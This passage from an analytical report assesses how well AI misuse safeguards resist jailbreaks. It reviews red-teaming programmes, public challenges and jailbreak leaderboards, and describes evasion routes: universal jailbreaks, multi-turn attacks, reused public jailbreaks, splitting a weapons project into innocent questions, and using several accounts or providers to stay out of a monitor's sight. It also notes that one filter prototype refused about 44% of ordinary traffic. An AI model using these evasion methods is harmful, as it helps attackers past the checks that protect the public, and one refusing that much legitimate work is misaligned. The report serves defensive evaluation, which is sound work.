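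If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker has about a 1% chance of succeeding before the account is banned, compared with 63% for someone who can make 1,000 attempts without being banned. The attacker will need about 100 accounts on average. If new accounts are free, the bans only delay the attacker.

According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave considers bans weak for now because resellers make replacement accounts cheap. Gleave suggests a minimum deposit, which makes replacing accounts expensive without requiring proof of identity. If each ban costs the attacker a $100 deposit, getting past one layer costs about $10,000 on average. Getting past two such layers costs about $20,000 if the attacker can search them separately, and about $10 million if the attacker can see only the combined result. These figures assume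 that the attacker remembers everything from one account to the next, as a person would.

After attackers discover a jailbreak, the damage depends on how soon the developer notices and how long the repair takes. If monitoring detects one harmful answer in 200, attackers will obtain 200 on average by the time the developer notices. At 50 answers a day, a repair that takes three days allows another 150, for a total of 350. Either shortening the repair to one day or doubling the detection rate would reduce the total to 250. The detection rate may be very low for the jailbreaks that matter most, because monitoring may also miss the harmful answers that the output filter missed.

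Repair also forces attackers to search again. If they take 60 days on average to find a working jailbreak and each one lasts a week, one will exist for 7 of every 67 days, or about 10% of the time. An occasional user who tries the system on a random day will usually find no working jailbreak. Someone planning a serious attack can wait for the next one, so how much help they can get in a week matters more. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes a simulation that combines the date on which a universal jailbreak becomes available with estimates of how long attackers persist and how likely they are to succeed.

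### Assumptions about the attacker

An effort figure is valid for a particular kind of attacker, just as a pfd is valid for a particular mix of demands. FAR.AI's dollar estimates assume a low-effort attacker who uses FAR.AI's own toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that, for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A developer who relies on an effort estimate needs to know the likely attackers' skills, tools, budget and patience.

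The unit used to measure effort also matters. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two attacks with the same number of attempts can need very different amounts of computing power, for example because one uses additional models. Limits on accounts make attempts on the live system harder but don't stop attackers from practising on a similar model on their own hardware. The problem is worse for the motor controller, where a lock-out is useless because the attacker can do the whole search offline. There is also little agreement on how to compare different testers' results. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they compare across models.

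Gashi and colleagues take the number of possible keys as given, and consider estimating such quantities from available knowledge the most important research problem in security assessment. The estimate can also change suddenly. Littlewood and colleagues expect attackers to invent methods that neither the attackers nor the system's owner had imagined at the start. An engineer who assessed Wi-Fi Protected Setup in 2010 could have counted ten million valid PINs, multiplied by 1.3 seconds per attempt and concluded that a full search would take 150 days. The arithmetic would have been correct, but once an attacker noticed what the router's replies revealed, the search took four hours.

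## Experiments with fixed tests and with attackers who adapt

Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring security by attacker effort, but left open whether the chance of a breach stays the same from one hour of work to the next. If it does, breaches follow the same statistics as random hardware failures. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) tested this by letting students attack a real computer system and recording how long they worked. They concluded in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* that the chance stays roughly the same, but only during one phase of an attack.

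### Students against a university network

*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the seven-week pilot. The target was a network of 22 Unix workstations and a file server, which other people kept using as normal. The attackers were 13 final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time, and they had ordinary user accounts. They were not allowed to work together and had to report the effort behind each attack, including work away from the system. The researchers discouraged the administrator from changing the system to stop them. The students submitted 25 breach reports, and about two thirds of their methods were standard.

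Even counting the breaches was difficult, because some students reported two successive steps as one breach and others as two. Olovsson and colleagues therefore warn that the totals mean little by themselves. Any rate of breaches per hour depends on how people count successive steps.

Jonsson and Olovsson divide an attack into three phases, based on the pilot and a later experiment. In the learning phase, attackers are still getting to know the system and rarely succeed. *Security intrusion process* (1997), a companion article, attributes any breaches in this phase to luck. In the standard attack phase, attackers work through known methods and breaches are much more frequent. In the innovative attack phase, they have to invent new methods, and breaches become rare again.

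Within the standard phase, the times between breaches looked exponentially distributed, as they would if every hour of work had the same chance of success. If so, the average breach rate is enough to calculate the chance that the system survives a given amount of work. The finding supports Littlewood's view that deliberate acts can be a random process from the system owner's point of view, and Jonsson and Olovsson suggest that traditional reliability methods could apply.

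The support is only partial. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996), a doctoral thesis based on the same experiments, says only that an exponential model is "not improbable" in the standard phase. A small sample consistent with one distribution is often consistent with several others. The standard phase may also be the least relevant to AI safeguards. Developers train their filters on known jailbreaks, and if the filters stop all of these, attackers have to invent new methods almost at once, whereas the experiments found a constant rate only for known methods.

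### Forecasts from a fixed source of requests

Some of the best evidence for claims based on failure per demand comes from an Anthropic study of language models, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A test with 1,000 requests may miss a failure that appears once the model has answered millions. The researchers try to predict such failures from requests that have not yet produced any.

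An ordinary test records only whether each request got a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that it would get one, which they call its elicitation probability. This is the difficulty function θ(x) with the model as the only layer. Most of the values are tiny, and much of the risk comes from the few largest. Let p(n) be the value that only one request in n exceeds, which serves as a forecast of the largest value among n requests. Jones and colleagues assume, with some support from the statistics of extreme values, that for large n

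−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten largest values in the test.

Suppose that p(100) is 10^-6 and p(1,000) is 10^-4. The tenfold increase in requests reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that every further tenfold increase will reduce it by another third, to 2.67 for 10,000 requests and 1.78 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.002 and 0.017. So although no request in the test came close to working reliably, the developer should expect one among 100,000 that works about one time in 60. The formula for failure-free tests cannot predict this, because it doesn't account for how close each request came to working.

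To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these as a test set to forecast the largest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error across all settings was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low and so understated the risk.

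Most of these results concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is only a proxy for useful help. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of information. The forecasts in that experiment were off by an average factor of only 1.5, and they were right 75% of the time about whether at least one request would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

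These results are good, given that the quantity of interest is partly random. However, Jones and colleagues assume that the requests the system receives in use come from the same source as the test requests, and that adversaries do not adapt. They hope that, for many kinds of risk, past requests represent future ones, which is plausible for everyday misuse of a popular chatbot.

Another of their experiments shows how much the forecast risk can depend on the source of the requests. They used the forecasts to choose between two models as writers of harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the largest elicitation probability was higher for Sonnet's requests and grew faster as the number of requests increased. A developer who had tested only with Haiku's requests would have underestimated the risk from Sonnet's. This difference arose even though neither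 model was adapting its requests to earlier answers.

### Three tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an input filter and an output filter, which the company trained on examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a red-teaming programme that offered people money for breaking the system, and a fixed test with synthetic attacks. Anthropic's announcement of the method (2025) adds the results of a public challenge. All three tested the same method, but not the same versions of the filters.

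| | Paid programme | Fixed test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Strict prototype | Improved version | Demonstration version |
| Source of attacks | 183 active testers | 10,000 synthetic prompts | 339 participants |
| Working time | About 4,720 hours | None (automated) | About 3,700 hours |
| Target | Ten questions on several kinds of weapon | Ten questions on chemical weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
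| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% of prompts succeeded | Four people got all eight answers, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

Anthropic invited 405 people to the paid programme, told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The estimate of 4,720 hours has a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. At full detail, no report answered more than five. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate, this result supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that similar testers would need at least 1,600 hours on average to find one. Using the lower end of the interval reduces that figure to 1,100 hours.

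One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a deployment error that let some text through after the output filter had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count it because the filters themselves had worked, which is reasonable in a study of filters. A probability of failure on demand (pfd) for the whole system would have to include it, and the count of failure-free tests would have started again from zero. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to use.

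For the fixed test, the researchers combined jailbreaking techniques and kept only prompts that obtained harmful answers from a model without safety training. Without the filters, 86% of the prompts succeeded. The filters also stopped more than 95% of 5,681 separate attempts that used techniques absent from their training data. With 10,000 independent prompts, the random error in the 4.4% success rate with the filters would be less than half a percentage point. The real uncertainty is larger because the prompts all asked the same ten questions and shared a limited set of techniques.

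The public challenge ran for a week in February 2025. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions, one level at a time, and received feedback from an automated grader on whether each answer was good enough. Nobody completed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case.

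Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Someone who wants to build a weapon has no grader to check the answers, and the company left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have repaired them. Both points are fair, although a real attacker may have much more than a week.

Anthropic found that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome if it had run the grader again. This made little difference to a contest that depended on a handful of winners. But in a test meant to support a pfd of one in 1,000, an error rate of 2.6 in 1,000 would exceed the claimed failure rate.

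### Why the verdicts differ

The defence looks weak in the fixed test if the aim is to block every harmful answer, because an attacker with a 4.4% chance on each independent attempt would need about 23 attempts on average to get one such answer. The paid programme makes the same method look strong, mainly because its target was much rarer, an attack that works on all ten questions.

Sharma and colleagues care most about universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs reliable help with most of them. In a simple model they describe as illustrative, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the best tester's six answers out of ten. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all 20 steps is 0.6^20, or about one in 27,000. But the steps are no longer independent once someone finds a universal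 jailbreak, because an attack that works at one step will probably work at the next. The calculation therefore holds only until then.

The paid programme produced no universal jailbreak and the public challenge produced one, but this difference could easily be chance. The challenge accounted for 3,700 of the combined 8,420 hours, so if universal jailbreaks turned up at the same rate in both tests, a single discovery would fall in the challenge 44% of the time. The number of people who got every answer is better evidence of a real difference. Four people did so in the challenge, while no report in the paid programme covered all the questions. If the rates were equal, all four would fall in the challenge only about 4% of the time. The filters, questions and feedback all differed between the tests, so the results cannot show which of these was responsible.

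The timing of the four completions is also hard to reconcile with a constant rate. If each had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance of all four falling on the last two would have been less than 1%. Part of the delay arose because participants had to work through eight levels and Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day. Participants may also have learned from their failures. Whatever the cause, if the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody had completed it.

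Fixed tests can also overstate a defence's strength when developers reuse old attacks that were not aimed at it. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the requests from the paid programme and ran them against several versions of the defence. The requests succeeded about 14% of the time against refusal training alone, 2% with an input filter added and 0.5% with both filters. An improved set of filters did better still, but Sharma and colleagues caution that the testers had not aimed their requests at that version. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) show that the resulting error can be large. Standard attacks succeeded 0% of the time against a layered pipeline, while an attack adapted to it succeeded 71% of the time.

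### The successor system

After the public challenge, Anthropic kept testing and trying to improve the original design. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 high-risk vulnerabilities for this "last generation" of filters. Four were attacks that got answers to all the target questions at half detail or better. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each of the four. This is far less than the 1,600 hours calculated for the prototype, partly because the 27-hour average counts only the time of testers who succeeded.

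The final version of the successor, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluates each answer together with the request behind it. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that produced answers to all eight questions at half detail.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
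| First version with joint judgement of request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The rates in the last column can help to compare versions, although they are not pfds. The final version's rate is about a quarter of the last generation's, but with so few discoveries, this could be luck. If the two versions were equally easy to break per attempt, the final version would have had at most one of the 14 discoveries about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer versions gives stronger evidence of improvement, since a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Both calculations assume that discoveries are independent and testers are equally skilled, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards during the testing.

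The two-stage version provides the clearest comparison between groups of attackers, because both groups attacked the same system. Paid testers made 569,000 attempts in the bounty programme without finding an attack that got detailed answers to all the questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. A developer who had relied on the bounty alone would have concluded that nobody could find a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic introduced the final version, it wrote that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences.

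Total hours can also mislead. The person who found the final version's one high-risk vulnerability needed only 30 hours, which matters more than the total of 1,736 to a developer worried about a single skilled attacker.

### What a failed attack can show

A successful attack proves that the joint failure region is not empty and that an attacker could reach it. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the safeguard may have no weakness of the kind the attackers sought, or it may have one they did not find. Suppose a safeguard has a universal jailbreak that testers take 2,000 hours on average to find, with the same chance of finding it in each hour. A 1,000-hour test will then miss it 61% of the time.

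A long search that finds no jailbreak can still show that some kinds are unlikely to exist. If the prototype of Constitutional Classifiers had contained a universal jailbreak that took testers 300 hours to find on average, the chance of missing it in 4,720 hours would have been less than one in a million, or about one in 50,000 with the lowest estimate of total hours. These figures assume that different testers' hours can be added together and that the rate of discovery is constant, so they are too low if many testers tried the same ideas. But the programme is good evidence that people like its participants could not easily break that version.

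This testing is much weaker evidence about people whose skills or motives differ from the testers'. Sharma and colleagues note that their testers represent only a subset of potential adversaries. They also note that testers received payment once they obtained half the detail an unguarded model would give, so stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The most successful reports mostly exploited the grading rules instead of defeating the filters. Some of the 4,720 hours therefore went into finding weaknesses in the scoring, which would not help someone who needed instructions that work.

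Jones and colleagues describe a similar limit on automated searches. A search can miss a behaviour because it covers the wrong kinds of input or stops before reaching the best input. It can also find failures so rare that ordinary users would never encounter them, although an attacker who ran the same search could.

Checking whether the attackers could have succeeded would make a failed attack more informative. Olovsson and colleagues considered planting weaknesses in the university network to get more data, but decided against it because the results might have been unrealistic. In a test of AI safeguards, planted weaknesses could show how good the testers are. If the testers found nine out of ten planted weaknesses and no others, that would be fairly convincing evidence that there were no others, at least of similar difficulty. The deployment error in the paid programme was an accidental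 test of this kind, and at least one participant took advantage of it. The method cannot measure how well testers would invent an entirely new kind of attack, because the developer can only plant weaknesses it already knows how to create.

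## What released models show

One developer organised the tests of Constitutional Classifiers, and they cover only its own filters. Other organisations attack models from several companies, often the publicly available versions, which makes it possible to compare developers and track safeguards across releases. But three of the main testers report results in different units: an expert's time, money, and the chance of success per attempt.

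### Hours, dollars and percentages

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system with an existing public attack. The later system took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. The Institute had found a universal jailbreak for each system it had tested.

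*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the nonprofit FAR.AI, which measures models' security in money, tested models in June and July 2026. A program combined known jailbreaking techniques at random into 1,000 candidate attacks, and an experienced tester specified another 500 by hand. FAR.AI first tried each candidate on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Candidates that succeeded on at least half of a domain's requests were tried on 24 new ones, and those that passed that round were tried on a full set of 72. A candidate that succeeded on at least 75% of the full set counted as universal in that domain.

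The random search cost an average of $58 per universal jailbreak found for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one by this method would cost at least $14,200.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a safeguard breaks in one attempt. In early December 2026, it listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was at 2.3% and 3.3%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon was at 5.7% and 6.2%.

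| | UK AI Security Institute | Timm and colleagues | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Expert's working time | Dollars spent on the search | Chance of a break per attempt |
| Target | A universal jailbreak | An attack that works on 75% of a domain's requests | A single break |
| Source of attacks | Experts who can invent new attacks | Random combinations of known techniques | A private set of jailbreak attacks |
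| Result | From 10 minutes to over 7 hours, and every system broke | $58 and $278 for two models, no break for the other two | 1.4% to 6.2% for three new models |

### Which figure is a pfd

Only Gray Swan's figure has the form of a probability of failure on demand (pfd). It is an average over a collection of attacks, which takes the place of the operational profile. Gray Swan gets attacks from its public competitions, which have paid participants over $1 million in prizes. The 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore estimates its pfd when the demands come from people like those competitors. The model probably fails less often across all harmful requests, because ordinary users also send many blunt ones that are easy to refuse, and more often against someone who has studied it.

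A pfd of 1.4% would be poor for a protection system. It is 14 times the one in 1,000 that Sizewell B's software had to meet and slightly worse than the one in 100 that EDF Energy's test demonstrated.

The UK AI Security Institute's times measure attacker effort, and the Institute expects a novice would take far longer than its experts. Each time may also come from a single search. If two systems were equally hard to break and the chance of success stayed the same from minute to minute, the second search would still take at least 40 times as long as the first in one pair of searches out of 41. The improvement from 10 minutes to 7 hours is therefore probably real, especially since the later system required a new attack, but the factor of 40 is very uncertain.

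FAR.AI's prices depend on a failure rate that treats each whole candidate attack as one demand and counts a failure if the attack is universal in at least one domain. Of the 1,000 random candidates, 63 (6.3%) were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 (1.8%) against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 candidates the experienced tester put together, 77% were universal against Grok and 46% against Gemini. The models and the stock of techniques were the same, so a better choice of combinations raised the failure rate 12-fold for Grok and about 26-fold for Gemini.

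The lower limit of $14,200 for the other two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from the calculation for failure-free tests. If none of 1,000 random candidates is universal, fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such candidates are universal, at 95% confidence. Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at more than 100 million, so as many as 300,000 could be universal without contradicting the result. The limit is the same for both models because it reflects how far FAR.AI searched. The models may still differ a great deal in how hard they are to break.

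The automated grader may also have undercounted successes. When people checked 600 of its verdicts, it had missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. At the biology error rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. This may help explain why the cost estimates include no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models, but it cannot be the only reason, because ten of the tester's candidates passed the threshold in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. The grader may make fewer mistakes on the strongest attacks.

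The estimated prices depend on assumptions about how the attacker works. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average of $24 per universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding just one and confirming that it works reliably, with a correction for near-duplicate candidates. The estimate is $206 for an attacker who first screens candidates with a few requests, and $954 for one who doesn't. The models ranked in the same order under every setting they tried, so the prices are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

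### Fifty attempts at 1.4%

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% chance of success on each one would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.986^50) and a 90% chance in 163.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because 1.4% is an average over different attacks. If every attack in the collection has a 1.4% chance of working each time someone sends it, repeating any one of them 50 times gives the 51%. The average would also be 1.4% if that share of the attacks always worked and the rest never did. Someone who picked one attack and repeated it 50 times would then still have only a 1.4% chance, while someone who tried 50 different attacks would have about a 51% chance and could reuse the first one that worked to get an answer every time. Attackers will do better than the formula predicts if they learn from refusals, and worse if they lose their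 accounts early.

Gray Swan's competitions show that successful attacks can be spread very unevenly across participants. For its November 2026 challenge, the company lists 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks, a success rate of 2.8%. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance of success, a participant who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one break. The average participant made more than 1,200 attempts, yet only 1,179 people (26%) had any success. Many of the others may have stopped after a few messages, so differences in skill need not explain the whole gap. Those who did succeed averaged 133 breaks each, so the overall rate describes neither group well.

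What counts as an "attempt" also varies. In these competition figures, it is one message from a user. Gray Swan instead divided breaks by chats in an earlier challenge it ran with the UK AI Security Institute, and a chat can contain many messages. The choice of unit can change the result considerably. In May 2026, the networking company Cisco tested 15 closed models with both single messages and longer conversations. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% with longer conversations for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Cisco recommends a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

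### Where the rankings agree and disagree

The results can't all be compared model by model, because the UK AI Security Institute does not name the systems it compares and Gray Swan's latest results are for newer models than those FAR.AI tested. Developers can still be compared, and OpenAI's models did better than Google's in tests by FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Cisco. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's search, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Both GPT-6.2 models had lower break rates than Gemini 4 Neon in Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests, and GPT-5.4 did better than Gemini 3 Pro in both of Cisco's tests.

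The results for GPT-5.5 are harder to reconcile. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the UK AI Security Institute developed one in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger version. Even against the same version, the two tests would probably have produced different results, because FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Even at $500 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $3,000, far below the $14,200 that FAR.AI gives as a lower limit on the cost of jailbreaking models that withstood its search. That limit applies to someone who combines known techniques at random, and an expert can find a cheaper way.

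GPT-5.6 may be a similar case. Penligent, a security vendor, discusses the Institute's attacks on the model and concludes that capable cyber models remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. It also cautions that the public evidence does not show an ordinary ChatGPT user could reproduce the Institute's attacks.

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, which come from the same four companies whose models FAR.AI compared. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that each platform produced a usable attack plan in less than 12 hours. Two of the plans were for bombings and two for attacks on the electricity grid. Each platform's safeguards reacted before it produced the plan, for example by refusing or by suspending the account.

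This does not contradict FAR.AI's finding that Claude and GPT models resisted its attacks. The auditors used earlier versions of these models and needed only one plan from each platform, whereas FAR.AI looked for attacks that work across most requests in a domain.

Rankings also depend on the type of harm. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break overall in FAR.AI's test, but in biology it withstood the search, as Claude Fable 5 did. A buyer who wants one number for a model's safeguards has to choose an operational profile by deciding how much weight to give each kind of harm.

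A buyer cannot infer the strength of a model's safeguards from its general ability. The UK AI Security Institute compared the two using data from a Gray Swan competition and found almost no relationship, with differences in capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The Institute attributes stronger safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them.

### Old jailbreaks and new models

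A new release does not always remove old weaknesses. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused every direct harmful request. But a jailbreak posted on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on all the harmful requests and took about 15 minutes of effort to use. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, succeeded 99.6% of the time.

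DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows unusually clearly how little a pfd can mean without its operational profile. If one harmful request in 1,000 uses the public jailbreak and the rest are direct, the model's pfd is about one in 1,000. If half use it, the pfd is 50%. One popular post about the jailbreak could raise the pfd from the first figure towards the second overnight, with no change to the model.

Developers can repair a model that runs on their own servers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. But nobody can recall copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that people have already downloaded. Its users can also remove some safeguards, and Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Test results for open-weight models are likely to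 become too optimistic over time, because attackers can share new methods and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded.

A newer model may resist jailbreaks better in one domain and worse in another. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal biological jailbreaks in the tester's set fell from ten to zero. In the other four domains, Timm and colleagues found about as many as before or more, and the random search found more overall. A developer that reported only the biological result could truthfully claim progress, even though an attacker interested in explosives or hacking would have found the new model no harder to jailbreak.

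OpenAI says in its safety report on GPT-5.6 that it used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and that it would continue automated testing during deployment. The total measures how hard the company looked, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate without knowing how well the search finds new kinds of attack.

### When the demands themselves change

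A request to an AI model can become a demand when the model gets better at answering it, whereas the list of events that require a reactor trip changes only when the plant does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A much weaker model's failure to refuse such a request would have done little harm. A filter's record on the weaker model therefore contains few relevant tests, and a class with few tests supports only a very weak claim, as in the worked example with five classes.

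On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Although Claude Fable 5 had withstood FAR.AI's search in July, Anthropic was not persuaded that its existing filters were good enough for future models. The pause also avoids the problem of estimating a pfd for those models, since the public can't send requests to unreleased models.

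Better models also attract different users. The Next Web reports that hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model. Experts who examined some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. Timm and colleagues also cite lone attackers who used models to plan shootings and bombings, a terrorist group that used them in combat and daily operations, and states that used them for cyberattacks. These users differ in skill, patience and what they ask for, so each new group changes both the number and the mix of demands. If ten times as many people ask for help with a weapon, the filters will fail ten times as often even if the pfd stays the same.

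Whether a request counts as a demand on the safeguards can depend on who sends it. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities of GPT-5.6 for trusted defenders. The safeguards should allow a request for help with an exploit from one of these defenders but block the same request from anyone else. A test set containing only prompts cannot represent this difference.

When someone splits a harmful task into many questions, the failure rate depends on what counts as a demand. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites OpenAI research suggesting that making a weapon would require repeated questions over weeks or months. Suppose someone divides such a project into 200 questions that a student might reasonably ask, and the filters allow them all. A developer who counts each harmful question as a demand would record no demands and no errors, while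 one who counts the whole project as a demand would record one failure. Both counts are legitimate, but the first provides no evidence about whether the filters can stop a whole project.

Long projects give account monitoring more opportunities to detect an attacker. If each of the 200 questions has a 2% chance of alerting the monitors, independently of the others, there is a 98% chance of at least one alert. An attacker can reduce that chance by using several accounts or splitting the project between companies, so that no single monitor sees the whole pattern.

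OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 makes a related argument, that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the whole chain. Like the 20-step model of Sharma and colleagues, this argument is much weaker against someone who has a universal jailbreak.

Attackers can also choose which company's model receives the demand. Timm and colleagues warn that someone refused by one model may simply try another. A low failure rate on Claude therefore protects the public less if Grok will answer the same question. A low rate still matters when only the best-protected model is capable enough to help.

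### What is missing from the record

Published misuse cases are not enough to estimate a probability of failure on demand (pfd). They include some of the failures, but they omit undetected misuse and usually don't report how many harmful requests the safeguards blocked. If a developer finds 100 cases, the true total would be about 200 if monitoring catches half of them, or 2,000 if it catches one in 20. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or better monitoring. The cases most likely to be missing are those in which an attacker got past every layer without looking suspicious, and these are the cases needed to estimate how often all the layers fail together.

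Developers may also have no record of some jailbreaks that researchers discover. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report them to companies. Outsiders may therefore collectively know of more weaknesses than a developer has listed.

Outside testers' measurements depend on what they can do and how much time they get. GAO notes that the time needed to obtain an attack plan could vary with the topic and the user's experience. FAR.AI's testers used the same interface as paying customers, while government experts may work with a developer before release and learn more about the developer's safeguards. However, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, which makes them more likely to miss a jailbreak.

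## What written safety arguments claim instead

A developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait for a complete record of misuse, so it has to argue from the evidence it has. Engineers in other industries set out such arguments in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes the British defence ministry's definition, under which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The environment matters to a safety case for the same reason it matters to a probability of failure on demand (pfd).

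Google DeepMind wants its safety cases to show that the risk from misuse is "tolerably low". The simplest argument is that the model is not capable enough to help with serious harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on this argument, but that it will stop working if models keep improving. Developers will then have to argue that their safeguards are good enough.

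### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, works through such an argument for an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that expected harm per year stays below a threshold.

The argument uses an estimate of attackers' time and contains no pfd. The developer pays a red team to attack the safeguards and records how many hours each member needs to get answers to a set of harmful requests. From these records, the developer estimates E(r), the time an attacker has to spend evading the safeguards to get r requests answered.

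Account bans count as extra time. The developer doesn't ban the testers, but tells them when it would have done so and adds hours to their score. A separate red team measures how long it takes to replace an account, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. Suppose a tester needs 10 hours per answer and would lose an account after every fifth answer. If a new account takes 20 hours to get, bans raise the effort per answer from 10 hours to 14. If a reseller can supply one in 10 minutes, bans add only two minutes per answer.

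The next step is to convert effort into harm. Let p_pre(t) be the probability that an attacker who works for time t succeeds with the help of an unguarded model, and let Q be the number of harmful requests the attacker makes per unit of time. Work that involves r requests takes r/Q with the unguarded model and r/Q + E(r) with the safeguards, so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this model the safeguards only delay attackers, and they prevent harm because some attackers give up before they succeed. If a is the expected number of attempts per year, D the expected damage from a successful attempt and f(t) the distribution of the time that attackers will spend, the expected harm per year is

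R = a × D × ∫ p(t)f(t) dt

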